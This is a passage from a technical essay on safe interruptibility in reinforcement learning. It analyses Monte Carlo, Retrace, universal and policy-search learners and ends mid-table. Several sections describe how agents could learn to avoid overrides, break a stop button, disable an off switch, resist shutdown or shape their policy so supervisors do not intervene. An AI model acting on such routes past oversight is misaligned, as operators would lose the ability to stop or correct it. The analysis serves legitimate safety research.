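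Letting some interruptions fail doesn't remove the bias. If an interruption in s3 takes effect with probability θ, a fraction 1 − θ of the unlucky episodes remains, and the estimate for a tends to γ·(2/3)/(2 − θ). This exceeds γ/2 when θ > 2/3, and safe interruptibility requires θ to tend to 1.

Deletion fails here because it selects episodes by what happened after the choice in s0. The environment moves at random to s3 or s4, and the designers discard one of the two outcomes. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deleting single interrupted steps is harmless, because the software determines whether a step is interrupted before the environment responds. They use this result to protect Q-learners that share an environment, by having each one ignore every step on which any of them was overridden. This works for one-step learners but not for Monte Carlo learners, which need every reward up to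 the end of the episode to compute a return.

### Reweighting them instead

Importance sampling keeps the episodes but counts some more than others. Let π be the base policy and ρ the interruptible policy that generated the data. For a pair (s, a), the rest of the episode gets the weight

w = the product, over all later steps k, of π(a_k | s_k) / ρ(a_k | s_k).

If the base policy would have produced this continuation twice as often as the interruptible policy does, the return counts double. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the learner doesn't need to know them. On average, the weighted return under ρ equals the plain return under π. The method comes in two forms:

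- Ordinary importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the number of episodes.
- Weighted importance sampling divides it by the sum of the weights.

Suppose the warehouse robot has one decision left, where the base policy always carries a box for a return of 1 and the override always drives indoors. With θ = 0.9, about one episode in ten is uninterrupted. Uninterrupted episodes have weight 1/0.1 = 10, and interrupted ones have weight 0. If two out of ten episodes are uninterrupted, the ordinary estimate is 20/10 = 2, which is more than the robot can ever receive, while the weighted estimate is 20/20 = 1. The ordinary estimate is correct on average but can vary widely. The weighted estimate stays within the range of the observed returns, but has some bias when there are few episodes.

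In the deletion example, if the override in s3 never picks the base policy's action, importance sampling gives the interrupted episodes no weight, as deletion does, but it gives extra weight to the episodes that pass through s3 uninterrupted. With θ = 0.9, of 2,000 episodes that begin with a, about 1,000 reach s4 and 100 pass through s3 uninterrupted. Each of those 100 gets weight 10, so the average reward is (1,000 × 2/3)/(1,000 + 100 × 10) = 1/3, which is correct. Deletion divides the same sum by 1,100 and gets 0.61.

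The weights multiply along an episode. Three decisions like the robot's would produce a weight of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000, and zero in the others. *Lecture 11* (van Hasselt, 2021) describes a partial remedy, which is to weight each reward only by the actions that came before it, since later actions cannot have affected it. This reduces the variance but leaves large weights on rewards that arrive late.

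### Every episode infinitely often, and still the wrong values

If θ stays fixed below 1, the law of large numbers ensures that the estimates converge to the correct values. But safe interruptibility requires θ to rise, so the policy that generates the data changes between episodes. Armstrong examines this case in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, writing θ_n for the value of θ in episode n. By Theorem 1, neither form of importance sampling is guaranteed to converge to the correct values, even if the agent generates every possible episode infinitely often.

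In the counterexample, the agent always moves from s1 to s2 for no reward, then ends the episode with action a, which pays −1, or action b, which pays −3. The base policy picks each with probability 1/2, so the correct value of the move from s1 is −2. The override in s2 forces b, with

θ_n = 1 − 1/(n·log n).

The agent ends episode n with a only if the interruption fails and the base policy picks a, which has probability 1/(2n·log n). As before, the sum of these probabilities is infinite but grows very slowly, so such episodes keep occurring but become rare. The expected number is about 1.7 in the first million episodes and another 0.2 in the next 999 million.

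When one does occur, its weight is (1/2)/[(1 − θ_n)/2] = n·log n. Episodes that end with b have a weight of about 1/2. Suppose a rare episode occurs at n = 1,000,000, after a long run of episodes that ended with b:

| Estimate of the value in s1 (correct: −2) | Just before | Just after | After 10 billion episodes with no other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | about −1.5 | about −15.3 | about −1.5 |
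| Weighted importance sampling | about −3 | about −1.07 | about −2.99 |

The rare episode has a weight of nearly 14 million, so it outweighs everything before it. Later rare episodes have even more effect. Each time one occurs, the ordinary estimate jumps to about −log n or lower, then drifts back to −1.5. The weighted estimate jumps closer to −1 each time, then drifts back to −3, so neither estimate converges to −2.

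Late in training, the agent will almost always be in one of the long gaps, so the drift matters more than the jumps. The weighted estimate is then close to −3, which is the agent's return if the override always works. Suppose s1 had a second action that always ended the episode with a return of −2.5. Moving on to s2 is better, at −2, but a learner that used the weighted estimate would usually avoid s2, where people interrupt it. If the second action instead always gave −1.75, a learner that used the ordinary estimate of −1.5 would usually go to s2, even though −2 is the worse return.

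Without an extra action of this kind, the example does not make the agent's choices worse. In the manuscript's algorithm, the weight for a pair covers only the actions after it, so the values of a and b in s2 are −1 and −3, which are both correct. Armstrong's conclusion that ordinary importance sampling cannot find the best action in s2 therefore doesn't follow from that algorithm. The manuscript also mislabels its lower bound on the weighted estimate, −1 − C/log n, as an upper bound. Neither error affects the theorem.

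Armstrong adds that convergence can also fail for θ_n = 1 − 1/n. In the ordinary form, each rare episode now has weight n, so it shifts an average over n episodes by about 1. Because these shifts keep recurring, the estimate does not converge.

### How slowly θ has to rise

Let σ_n = 1/(1 − θ_n), the largest factor that one decision can contribute to a weight. In a task with at most k interruptible decisions per episode, the variance of the weighted return in episode n is at most about σ_n^k. By a standard result, the average of independent returns converges if the sum of their variances, each divided by n², is finite. With σ_n = log n, the terms are (log n)^k/n², and their sum is finite for every k. In the counterexample, the terms are (n·log n)/n² = (log n)/n, and their sum is infinite.

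This also explains why Monte Carlo learners need a slower schedule than Q-learning. Suppose 1 − θ falls as 1/√n, as in the schedule that counts visits, and a useful episode must go uninterrupted at two decisions. Such an episode has probability 1/n and weight n, so the ordinary estimate keeps jumping by about the size of the return. Q-learning avoids this problem because the two uninterrupted decisions can occur in different episodes.

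Armstrong's Theorem 2 also covers episodes of unlimited length, in which the agent may pass through the same interruptible state many times. Both forms of importance sampling converge to the correct values of the base policy, with probability 1, if

- the base policy has some chance of reaching every state-action pair;
- σ_n never decreases after some point; and
- for some δ > 0 and all large enough n, σ_n raised to the power √(log n) is less than n^(1 − δ).

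The growing exponent takes the place of k, since no fixed number of decisions would be enough.

The main corollary is that θ_n = 1 − 1/log n works. This is the logarithmic schedule for one-step learners again, except that n counts episodes instead of time steps. Taking logarithms of the third condition with σ_n = log n gives

log log n < (1 − δ)·√(log n).

The ratio of log log n to √(log n) is at most 2/e, or about 0.74, so δ = 1/4 satisfies the condition for every n ≥ 3. Armstrong uses δ = 1/2, which is valid only from about n = 10^32.

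By another corollary, the weights stay bounded however fast θ_n rises if the override takes each of the base policy's actions with at least some fixed probability. But an override that prevents dangerous actions cannot meet this condition.

Estimates can be very unreliable even when they converge. In another of Armstrong's examples, an agent can repeat a round that gives a reward of 1 and continues with probability p, and the override ends the episode. If interruptions fail with probability p or less, the weighted return has infinite variance. With p = 1/2, the variance becomes infinite once θ reaches 0.5. The theorem still applies, but an operator could not use the spread of the returns to judge how far the estimate is from the true value.

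Theorem 2 also does not prove safe interruptibility, because it concerns only the values of one fixed base policy. Armstrong explicitly leaves out how the agent should improve its policy. Definition 6 requires the base policy to become optimal, but a random policy stays random however accurately it is evaluated. An agent could repeatedly evaluate its policy and make it greedier, but this would require a proof that each evaluation lasts long enough. A fully greedy policy may also never reach some state-action pairs, which violates the first condition.

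### Why one-step learners need no weights

Importance sampling relies on the override making a fresh random draw at each decision. Armstrong's final example drops this assumption. The agent makes two decisions in a row, each with a reward of 1 for action a and 0 for b, and the base policy always takes a. In each episode, the override forces b at exactly one of the two decisions, chosen at random. The correct value of a at the first decision is 2 (the manuscript has 3/2), but no episode has a total reward of 2, so the learner has no suitable episode to weight more heavily.

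Q-learning avoids this problem because it combines information from different episodes. From the episodes in which the override acts first, it learns that taking a at the second decision is worth 1. From the others, it learns that taking a at the first decision gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second decision. Its estimate for the first decision is therefore 1 + 1 = 2.

One-step updates need no importance weights because they use estimates after a single executed action, as van Hasselt points out for Q-learning and related rules that average over the next action. Importance sampling, however, requires the probability of every executed action under the interruptible policy. Nobody knows those probabilities exactly if an override hands control to a human driver.

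### Passing rewards back over several steps

Many practical learners fall between these extremes. One-step updates are slow, because news of a reward travels back only one step at a time. Multi-step returns, which Rainbow normally uses, speed this up. For example, the two-step target for Q-learning is

r + γ·r′ + γ²·max_b Q(s″, b),

where r′ is the reward for the next action the agent executed and s″ is the state after that.

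In the two-state example from Theorem 8, suppose the agent takes a in s1 and receives a reward of 1, and the override forces b in s2, which gives a reward of 0 and leads back to s1. With the earlier estimate of 1.6 for a in s1, the two-step target is 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.4. With α = 0.1, Q(s1, a) falls to 1.58 instead of rising to 1.61. As θ tends to 1, the values in s1 settle at the same values as Sarsa's, so the learner avoids s2 even though it still takes a maximum over the table.

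*SACn* (2025) notes that the neural-network learners DQN and Soft Actor-Critic avoid this kind of mismatch by looking only one step ahead, and that Rainbow limits it by summing only a few rewards. A few steps may be tolerable when the mismatch comes from old data or occasional exploration, but even two can be too many when it comes from a systematic override.

Eligibility traces spread the effect further. A trace is a fading record of the state-action pairs the agent recently visited. After each step, the learner computes an error, the difference between the result and its earlier estimate, and passes part of this error back to every pair in the record. That part is multiplied by γλ for each step back, where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step learning.

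In a version called Peng's Q(λ), the trace never stops early. *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (Kozuno, Tang et al., 2021) proves that when a fixed policy μ generates the data, this algorithm finds the best policy of the form λμ + (1 − λ)π and converges to the values of that mixture. If μ includes interruptions, the agent plans as if they will continue, with their probability multiplied by λ. In the two-state example, avoidance gives a higher return once the override takes effect more than 30% of the time. With θ close to 1, the agent therefore learns to stay in s1 for any λ above 0.3.

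Kozuno and colleagues also prove that Peng's Q(λ) reaches the optimal policy if the policy generating the data gradually follows the greedy one. This assumption is reasonable for exploration, but an override that becomes more reliable prevents the data-generating policy from following the greedy one.

### Cutting the trace

The oldest correction, Watkins's Q(λ), cuts the trace whenever the agent executes a non-greedy action. If the override forces such an action, nothing that follows can affect the values of earlier choices. Daley (2026), in *Gated Q-learning*, reports that exploration cuts traces so often that most of the gain in speed disappears, and that many practitioners prefer to accept the bias of leaving traces uncut. As a compromise, Daley proposes multiplying the trace by a factor χ between 0 and 1 after a non-greedy action.

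For an interrupted learner, this partly restores the problem. With λ = 0.9 and χ = 0.5, the override in the two-state example counts as if it acted 45% of the time, and the agent avoids s2. But since the control software detects when an override has taken effect, designers could cut the trace completely at those steps and use the gentler factor only for exploration.

Retrace, by Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, sets the cut according to how unusual the action is. At each step it multiplies the trace by

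c = λ·min(1, π(a | s)/ρ(a | s)).

Retrace weights each step by the importance-sampling ratio, capped at 1. Suppose the base policy takes a in s2 with probability 0.95, and the override forces b with probability θ = 0.9. The interruptible policy then takes a with probability 0.095 and b with probability 0.905. The ratio for b is 0.05/0.905, or about 0.055, so almost nothing passes back to earlier steps after an interruption. The ratio for a is 10, which Retrace reduces to 1.

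Limiting the weights in a Monte Carlo average would bias it, since the rare uninterrupted episodes would no longer compensate for the missing ones. Retrace avoids this bias because it weights errors instead of returns. Each error compares the estimate for the executed action with the reward plus the base policy's average value in the next state. When the table is correct, these errors average zero, so weighting them does not shift the table. Munos and colleagues prove that for any c between 0 and the full ratio, the expected update has the correct values as its fixed point and brings any other table closer to them, whatever policy generated the data.

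This shows that interruptions do not change Retrace's target, but it does not quite establish safe interruptibility. The theorem about learning from sampled episodes requires the expected number of visits to each state-action pair in an episode to stay above a fixed positive number. If θ tends to 1 and the override never takes some action, the expected number of visits to pairs with that action tends to 0. The theorem also has a technical condition that holds if the agent is equally likely to take the greedy action in every state. An override that acts only in certain states makes those probabilities unequal, and in the two-state example the condition fails. Munos and colleagues list removing this condition as an open problem.

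## A universal agent for all deterministic computable environments

Every learner discussed so far relies on repetition. Q-learning and Sarsa need to take each action many times in the same state, and Monte Carlo learners need many similar episodes. Some agents never get this repetition. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot, which never returns to the same state as a conversation goes on.

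Orseau and Armstrong therefore also looked for a safely interruptible universal agent, one that learns to act well in every environment of a very large class. Their Theorem 18 covers all deterministic computable environments. An environment is computable if some program could generate its responses, and deterministic if the same history and action always lead to the same observation and reward. Such an environment may have infinitely many states and may contain traps.

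### Why AIXI will not do

The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives more prior weight to those that a short program can generate. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under these weights.

Definition 6 requires the base policy to become optimal in the true environment. AIXI can fail to do this even if nobody interrupts it, because its behaviour depends on the prior weights. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, using what they call a dogmatic prior. This prior can be built around any computable policy, such as staying indoors forever. It puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but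 gives no further reward once the agent deviates. It spreads the remaining weight, which is ε times as large, over the usual hypotheses.

While the agent stays indoors, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change and the agent never tests its belief about going outside. If values run from 0 to 1, AIXI expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from going outside. With ε = 0.01, it stays indoors as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward indoors.

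A less contrived prior can also make a Bayesian agent stop exploring too soon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. The first always pays 1/2. The second pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it pays 0 forever, which has a prior probability of 1/2. Early on, the second action is worth trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. With values again scaled to run from 0 to 1, another try is then worth at most

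(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.46,

which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action. The agent never tries again. If the second action starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent goes on earning half of what it could.

Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly asymptotically optimal (optimal on average in the limit) in all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the usual remedy is to add exploration. Orseau and Armstrong instead started from an agent with exploration built in.

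### The Lattimore–Hutter agent

Lattimore and Hutter proposed this agent in 2011. It has a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments, and it works in two modes:

- When exploiting, it finds the first environment on the list that fits its whole history and follows the optimal policy for that environment.
- At each step t, it starts an exploration phase with probability 1/t. For the next log t steps, it acts at random.

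Because the environments are deterministic, the agent can rule one out after a single wrong prediction. The agent has to explore in phases because a single random action may reveal nothing. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 at every step, but only after the agent has taken an unrewarded action twenty times in a row. The phases keep growing, so they eventually become long enough for any such sequence.

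The agent has the same advantage under interruptions as Q-learning because it plans as if it will carry out every action it chooses. The override is part of the agent, so it does not appear in any environment on the list. The history records the executed actions, so an interruption can never make the true environment look wrong. The main danger is that interruptions will cut exploration phases short and leave a wrong environment at the top of the list.

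### Two changes and what they cost

To eliminate a wrong environment, the agent may need to explore for τ steps in a row without an interruption. If the override is always trying to act, the probability of this is about (1 − θ_t)^τ. The agent must therefore start phases often enough that the sum over t of

(probability of starting a phase) × (1 − θ_t)^τ

is infinite for every τ. With the original starting probability of 1/t, a schedule of θ_t = 1 − 1/log t makes this sum finite as soon as τ is 2 or more. θ_t would have to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log log t.

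Orseau and Armstrong call this "unsatisfyingly slow", so they make the agent explore more by starting a phase with probability √(t + 1) − √t, which is about 1/(2√t). The sum is then infinite for θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), whatever τ is. The table compares the two versions at step one billion. Its exploration amounts assume that the agent is never interrupted.

| | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|
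| Probability of starting a phase at step t | 1/t | about 1/(2√t) |
| Expected phases so far | about 21 | about 32,000 |
| Expected random steps so far | about 215 | about 590,000 |
| Schedule for θ_t | 1 − 1/log log t | 1 − 1/log(t + 1) |
| Interruptions that fail | 33% | 5% |

The extra exploration takes up only about 0.06% of the agent's time, but it means nearly 600,000 random actions instead of about 200.

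The second change is to hold the exploitation policy fixed between exploration phases. The original agent switches to another candidate environment as soon as an observation contradicts the current one, while the modified agent waits until it has explored again. At step one billion, the average wait between phases is about 63,000 steps, so the agent could spend that long following a plan based on an environment that its observations have ruled out. Orseau and Armstrong made this change to simplify a proof and expect the theorem to hold without it.

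### Splitting the gap in two

Theorem 18 states that the modified agent, with base policy π_L, is safely interruptible in the weak sense in the true environment μ when θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1).

The agent moves down its list as it eliminates environments and never moves back up. It never passes μ, because no observation can contradict the true environment, so after a finite time it settles permanently on some environment ν. This environment may differ from μ, but it fits everything the agent ever observes. Let π_ν be the optimal policy for ν.

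On the histories that the interrupted agent produces, the gap in Definition 6 is the sum of two parts:

V(π\*) − V(π_L) = [V(π\*) − V(π_ν)] + [V(π_ν) − V(π_L)].

The first part is the loss from planning with ν instead of μ. The second is the loss from the exploration phases, when the agent doesn't follow π_ν. The theorem holds if the average of each part tends to 0.

Both halves of the proof use an approximation lemma. Because rewards are discounted, there is a number of steps, H(ε), after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, H(ε) is 44. By the lemma, if two policies, each in its own environment, produce the same history for the next H(ε) steps, their values differ by at most ε.

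### How a wrong environment gives itself away

Suppose that planning with ν is costly at some step, so that π_ν earns more than ε less than π\* would in the true environment. The separation lemma states that at least one of these two policies would then expose ν as wrong within H(ε/2) steps. There are two cases:

- ν overstates the value of its own policy by more than ε/2. Following π_ν then produces a different history from the one ν predicts, because by the approximation lemma equal histories would mean nearly equal values.
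- ν does not overstate it by that much. Then π\* really earns over ε/2 more than π_ν earns in ν. Since π_ν is the best policy in ν, π\* must also earn over ε/2 more in the true environment than it would in ν. Following π\* therefore exposes ν.

For instance, if ν wrongly predicts that sorting boxes will soon earn double the reward, the robot finds out by sorting boxes. But it has to explore to discover other errors, such as a wrong prediction that the loading bay is empty, which it can check only by going there.

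The proof now assumes that the average loss from using ν does not tend to 0, and derives a contradiction. Under this assumption, there is some ε > 0 such that, at arbitrarily late times, the costly steps make up more than a fraction ε of all steps so far. Let τ = H(ε/2). At a costly step k, the agent eliminates ν if

- it starts an exploration phase, which has probability about 1/(2√k);
- no interruption takes effect for τ steps, which has probability of about (1/log k)^τ or more; and
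- its random actions happen to match the policy that exposes ν, which has probability 1/m^τ if there are m actions.

Since τ is fixed, (1/log k)^τ eventually exceeds 1/k^(1/4), so the product is at least a constant times 1/k^(3/4). At any time t when the costly steps make up more than a fraction ε, the sum over them is at least a constant times

εt × 1/t^(3/4) = ε·t^(1/4).

This grows without limit. By the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent would eliminate ν with probability 1, but by definition it never does. The average loss from using ν must therefore tend to 0.

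The same calculation shows how fast θ_t can rise for this agent. The proof only requires (1 − θ_t)^τ to shrink more slowly than every fixed power of t. The schedule θ_t = 1 − exp(−√(log t)) also meets this condition, and it reduces the failure rate at step one billion from 5% to about 1%. But 1 − θ_t cannot itself be a power of t, such as 1/t^0.01, because raising it to a large enough power τ would make the sum finite.

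The guarantee has very little bearing on any realistic period. Suppose there are two actions and exactly one sequence of ten actions would expose ν, though the agent can start it at any time. If we count only sequences that begin with a phase, as the proof does, we would expect an uninterrupted agent to try it once by about step 1.4 million. If the override tries to act at every step and never takes the right actions, we would not expect this until about step 10^46.

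### A gap in the exploitation lemma

The second part of the loss comes from exploration. Once the agent has settled on ν, π_L and π_ν differ only during exploration phases. Each phase affects the steps it contains, at most about log t of them, and the steps just before it, whose discounted reward includes rewards from the phase. We count the last (t + 1)^(1/8) steps before each phase as affected, a number that grows slowly but without limit. At all other steps, the values of the two policies differ by an amount that tends to 0.

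The expected number of phases in the first t steps is less than √(t + 1). Multiplying this by the number of steps each phase disturbs gives a bound on the expected number of disturbed steps. By Markov's inequality, once t is large, the probability that more than (t + 1)^(3/4) of the first t steps are disturbed is at most about

2/(t + 1)^(1/8).

At any given late time t, the disturbed steps are therefore very likely to be a small share of the total. Orseau and Armstrong conclude from this that the average loss tends to 0 with probability 1, but this does not follow. The bound allows a small chance of an exception at each t, and these chances add up to infinity, so exceptions might keep occurring forever. The printed argument proves only convergence in probability, which is weaker than Definition 6 requires.

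The repair is short. Consider only the times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At t = 2^i, the bound is about 2/2^(i/8). These numbers form a geometric series with a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many of these times are exceptions. For a time t between 2^i and 2^(i+1), the number of disturbed steps so far cannot exceed the number at 2^(i+1), which is no later than 2t. The disturbed share at t is then at most about

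(2t)^(3/4)/t ≈ 1.7/t^(1/4),

which tends to 0. The finite period before the agent settles on ν also has no effect on the long-run average. Lattimore and Hutter used the same doubling times at the matching point of their own proof, and with this addition Theorem 18 holds.

### Weak, deterministic and uncomputable

The agent does not satisfy the strong version of Definition 6. It never stops starting new exploration phases, and these eventually last longer than the period that matters under discounting. Whenever a phase starts, the agent's value drops well below the optimum, however long it has been learning. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, at least for computable discounting. Their result does not cover randomized policies, so it leaves open whether some other universal agent could satisfy the strong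 version.

The restriction to deterministic environments matters more. If rain falls at random on the warehouse, every environment on the list will eventually mispredict the weather, so the agent would eliminate one after another and never settle on one. The operator is also part of the environment, since the stop signal reaches the agent as an observation. The theorem therefore assumes that the operator's button presses follow some computable rule exactly.

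Nobody can build the agent, because no program can list exactly the computable environments, and so none can find the first one that fits. A cleverer design would not help, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in this class. Given any such policy, one can write an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action the policy would not take and 0 for the action it would take.

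Smaller classes avoid this problem. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a computer with a source of random numbers could run their agent if a program can list the environments. One example is the class of finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. The proof of Theorem 18 works for these classes too, since it only needs the true environment to be on the list and the usual discounting by a constant factor γ. With some discounting schemes that give more weight to the distant future, no weakly optimal agent exists.

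### Environments with chance in them

Since 2016, researchers have found universal agents that also handle random environments. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random according to its current Bayesian weights. The agent follows the optimal policy for that environment over the period in which discounted future rewards still matter, then draws again. The expected gap between its value and the optimal value tends to 0, although the gap itself need not tend to 0 with probability 1.

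In 2019, Cohen and colleagues went further with an agent called Inq, which is strongly optimal in all computable random environments under ordinary discounting. Inq plans exploratory "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to follow those it expects to learn more from. As it runs out of things to learn, its probability of exploring at each step tends to 0, but it never stops exploring altogether.

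Nobody appears to have extended safe interruptibility to either agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues extended it to several learners sharing an environment, which is a different problem. Bayesian weights do not depend on who chose the actions, so interruptions would not bias what these agents infer from their observations. Unfinished exploration is again the main difficulty. Cohen and colleagues' proof requires Inq to have some chance of completing every expedition. If Inq takes each step of an m-step expedition with probability ρ, it completes the expedition with probability ρ^m. The proof shows that because the total information available to Inq is finite, the sum of ρ^(m+1) over time is also finite, so ρ tends to 0.

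Interruptions can multiply each term by (1 − θ_t)^m. With 1 − θ_t = 1/log t, the proof would show only that the sum of ρ^(m+1)/(log t)^m is finite. ρ could then exceed some fixed level infinitely often, though on at most about a constant times (log t)^m of the first t steps. The fraction of such steps goes to zero, so it seems possible to prove a weak version of safe interruptibility for Inq, but the strong version would need a new argument.

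AIQI, a more recent universal agent, would probably not be safely interruptible. Kim and Lee (2026) introduced it in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. It has no model of its environment. It predicts each action's return from the returns it has received so far, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI comes as close to optimal as its designers want when it generates its own history. They also prove that it can fall short when another policy generates the history, even where some other agent would succeed, because AIQI then prefers the actions that work best under that policy.

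An interrupted agent is in this position because the interruptible policy generates its history. In the two-state example from Theorem 8, the returns AIQI observes would include the losses from interruptions, so it should learn to stay in s1, as Sarsa and the unweighted Monte Carlo learners do.

### Trying everything, including the irreversible

The theorems about Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Theorem 18 drops this assumption, but the agent still has to explore forever. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that such exploration is dangerous. They assume that nothing the agent can do brings its value arbitrarily close to the maximum. Then, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or a strongly optimal agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed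 or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. For a weakly optimal agent, either the event happens or the agent stops having regular chances to cause it.

Suppose the agent has tried some plan only five times. Some computable environment has behaved like the true one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the sixth try. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must therefore try the plan again, and the same reasoning applies after every further try. If each try has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will.

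Suppose the Lattimore–Hutter agent regularly has the chance to destroy itself by some fixed sequence of τ actions, and an override always tries to stop it. The probability that the agent starts a phase, escapes interruption for τ steps and picks those actions is the same product as in the proof of Theorem 18. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent still carries out the sequence with probability 1. Any schedule for θ_t that lets the agent rule out every wrong environment in this way also lets it do whatever the override is meant to prevent.

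This is not a failure under Definition 6, because a destroyed agent is in an inescapable "hell" state, and the definition excludes such states.

Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn something, it lets a mentor, possibly a human, choose the actions. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor, and it hands over control less and less often. This guarantee is much weaker than optimality, since an agent with a poor mentor may perform poorly too, but it seems a better aim for any machine that can do permanent damage.

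### Would a superintelligent agent resist being shut down?

Orseau and Armstrong conclude from Theorem 18 that their universal agent "will not try to prevent" an operator from repeatedly forcing it to follow a suboptimal policy. They offer the agent as a "counter-example" to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's argument that a very capable agent may resist being shut down because shutdown would reduce its expected reward.

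The theorem refutes one version of the worry, that intelligence alone makes an agent resist interruption. The agent can learn any deterministic computable pattern and plan far ahead, but it eventually has almost nothing to gain, on average, from avoiding the override. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky describes the requirement as "it must not learn to avoid future interruptions", and the agent largely meets it in the limit.

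Omohundro and Bostrom were concerned with agents that foresee a shutdown and count the reward they would lose. The universal agent does not do this. It can learn everything about its environment, including when the operator will press the button, but it always plans as if its own choices will be carried out. If it planned with an accurate model of its own control software, it would follow the int-optimal policy, which Orseau and Armstrong's Theorem 8 shows can avoid interruptions. Their agent complies because its designers left out of its planning the fact that interruptions can override its choices. The theorem about the universal agent does not address whether designers could keep that fact out of a real superintelligent system's planning.

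The theorem also covers only overrides that work through the agent's own actions. An override that holds a robot still indefinitely fits the framework, but cutting the robot's power does not, and an agent whose model included a power cut would take it into account when planning. Experience can mislead an agent about this risk. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that AIXI grows more confident that it is safe the longer it survives, even if it could die at any step, because it can never observe its own death. An agent that ignores a coming power cut for this reason does not know about it, and might behave differently if it found out some other way.

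Even for overrides that fit the framework, it is too strong to say that the agent "will not try to prevent" them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites a formulation by Thornley in which an agent must shut down when someone presses the button, and must not try to prevent or cause the pressing. The universal agent has no lasting motive to do either. But before it settles on ν, it plans with whatever wrong environment is at the top of its list, and breaking the button may yield high reward in that environment. After it settles on ν, it still explores at random. If some fixed sequence of actions would break the button, and the agent regularly has the chance to carry it out, it eventually will with probability 1.

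## Policy search: learners that maximise the return they actually receive

The universal agent ignores interruptions because its designers left them out of its planning, and Q-learning and Safe Sarsa do so because their update targets exclude them. Policy search may not allow interruptions to be excluded in either way. These methods adjust the policy directly and keep the changes that raise the total reward, and some never estimate the value of any action.

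Orseau and Armstrong ended their 2016 paper unsure whether designers could easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* listed policy gradients, a widely used form of policy search, among the learners that are not safely interruptible but can sometimes become so with a simple modification. The 2016 paper gives such a modification only for Sarsa.

### When anything may change the action

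Langlois and Everitt widened the question with what they call a modified-action MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one more part, a function

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes a in state s when its policy is π.

Interruptions with a fixed θ are the special case in which P_A is the interruptible policy INT^θ(π). P_A can also describe a ban on certain actions, a worn motor, or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit on a small chip. Suppose a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a supervisor forbids the first. The probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. No fixed interruption policy produces this effect for every base policy, because the new probabilities depend on the original ones.

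The function takes the whole policy as input, so the change it makes in one state can depend on how the agent would behave in another. The change can also depend on activity inside the agent's neural network, if a supervisor inspects the network before letting the agent proceed.

In an ordinary MDP, several different objectives lead to the same optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt show that they come apart once something modifies the actions:

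| Objective | Typical learner | Where the next action in the target comes from | What the learned policy is best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | No target; the learner scores whole policies | The task with the modifications |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The highest entry in the table | The task without them |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa (Safe Sarsa) | The base policy | The task without them |
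| Empirical policy value | Ordinary Sarsa | The executed action | Neither: it allows for later modifications but not the current one |

They also distinguish two ways an agent can escape a modification. It can steer towards states where the override constrains it less, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its own policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in. Reward maximisation gives an agent an incentive to do both. The objective behind ordinary Sarsa gives it an incentive only to steer towards such states, and the other two objectives give it neither incentive.

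Their convergence results all follow from one theorem about learners that update towards r + γ·Q(s′, a′). If the rule that supplies a′ converges, the learning rates meet the usual conditions and the resulting equations have a solution, the table of Q-values converges to that solution. For Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, the solution is always Q\*, the table for the unmodified task, regardless of how the modification works. For ordinary Sarsa, there may be no solution, or more than one, if the modification depends on the policy.

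The positive results still require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. An ε-greedy policy cannot guarantee this here, because a modification may rule out an action.

### Scoring whole policies

An evolution strategy starts from one set of policy parameters and tries random variations on it. It runs each variation for a while, adds up the reward, and moves the parameters towards the variations that scored best. If an override reduces a variation's reward, its score is lower, and because the method uses only these scores, it cannot distinguish that loss from any other.

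The two-state example from Theorem 8 shows the effect. The override forces b in s2, which costs the agent a reward of 1. There are four policies that always take the same action in the same state:

| Action in s1 | Action in s2 | Return from s1 without interruptions | Return from s1 with θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 2 | 1.40 |
| a | b | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| b | a | 1.80 | 1.80 |
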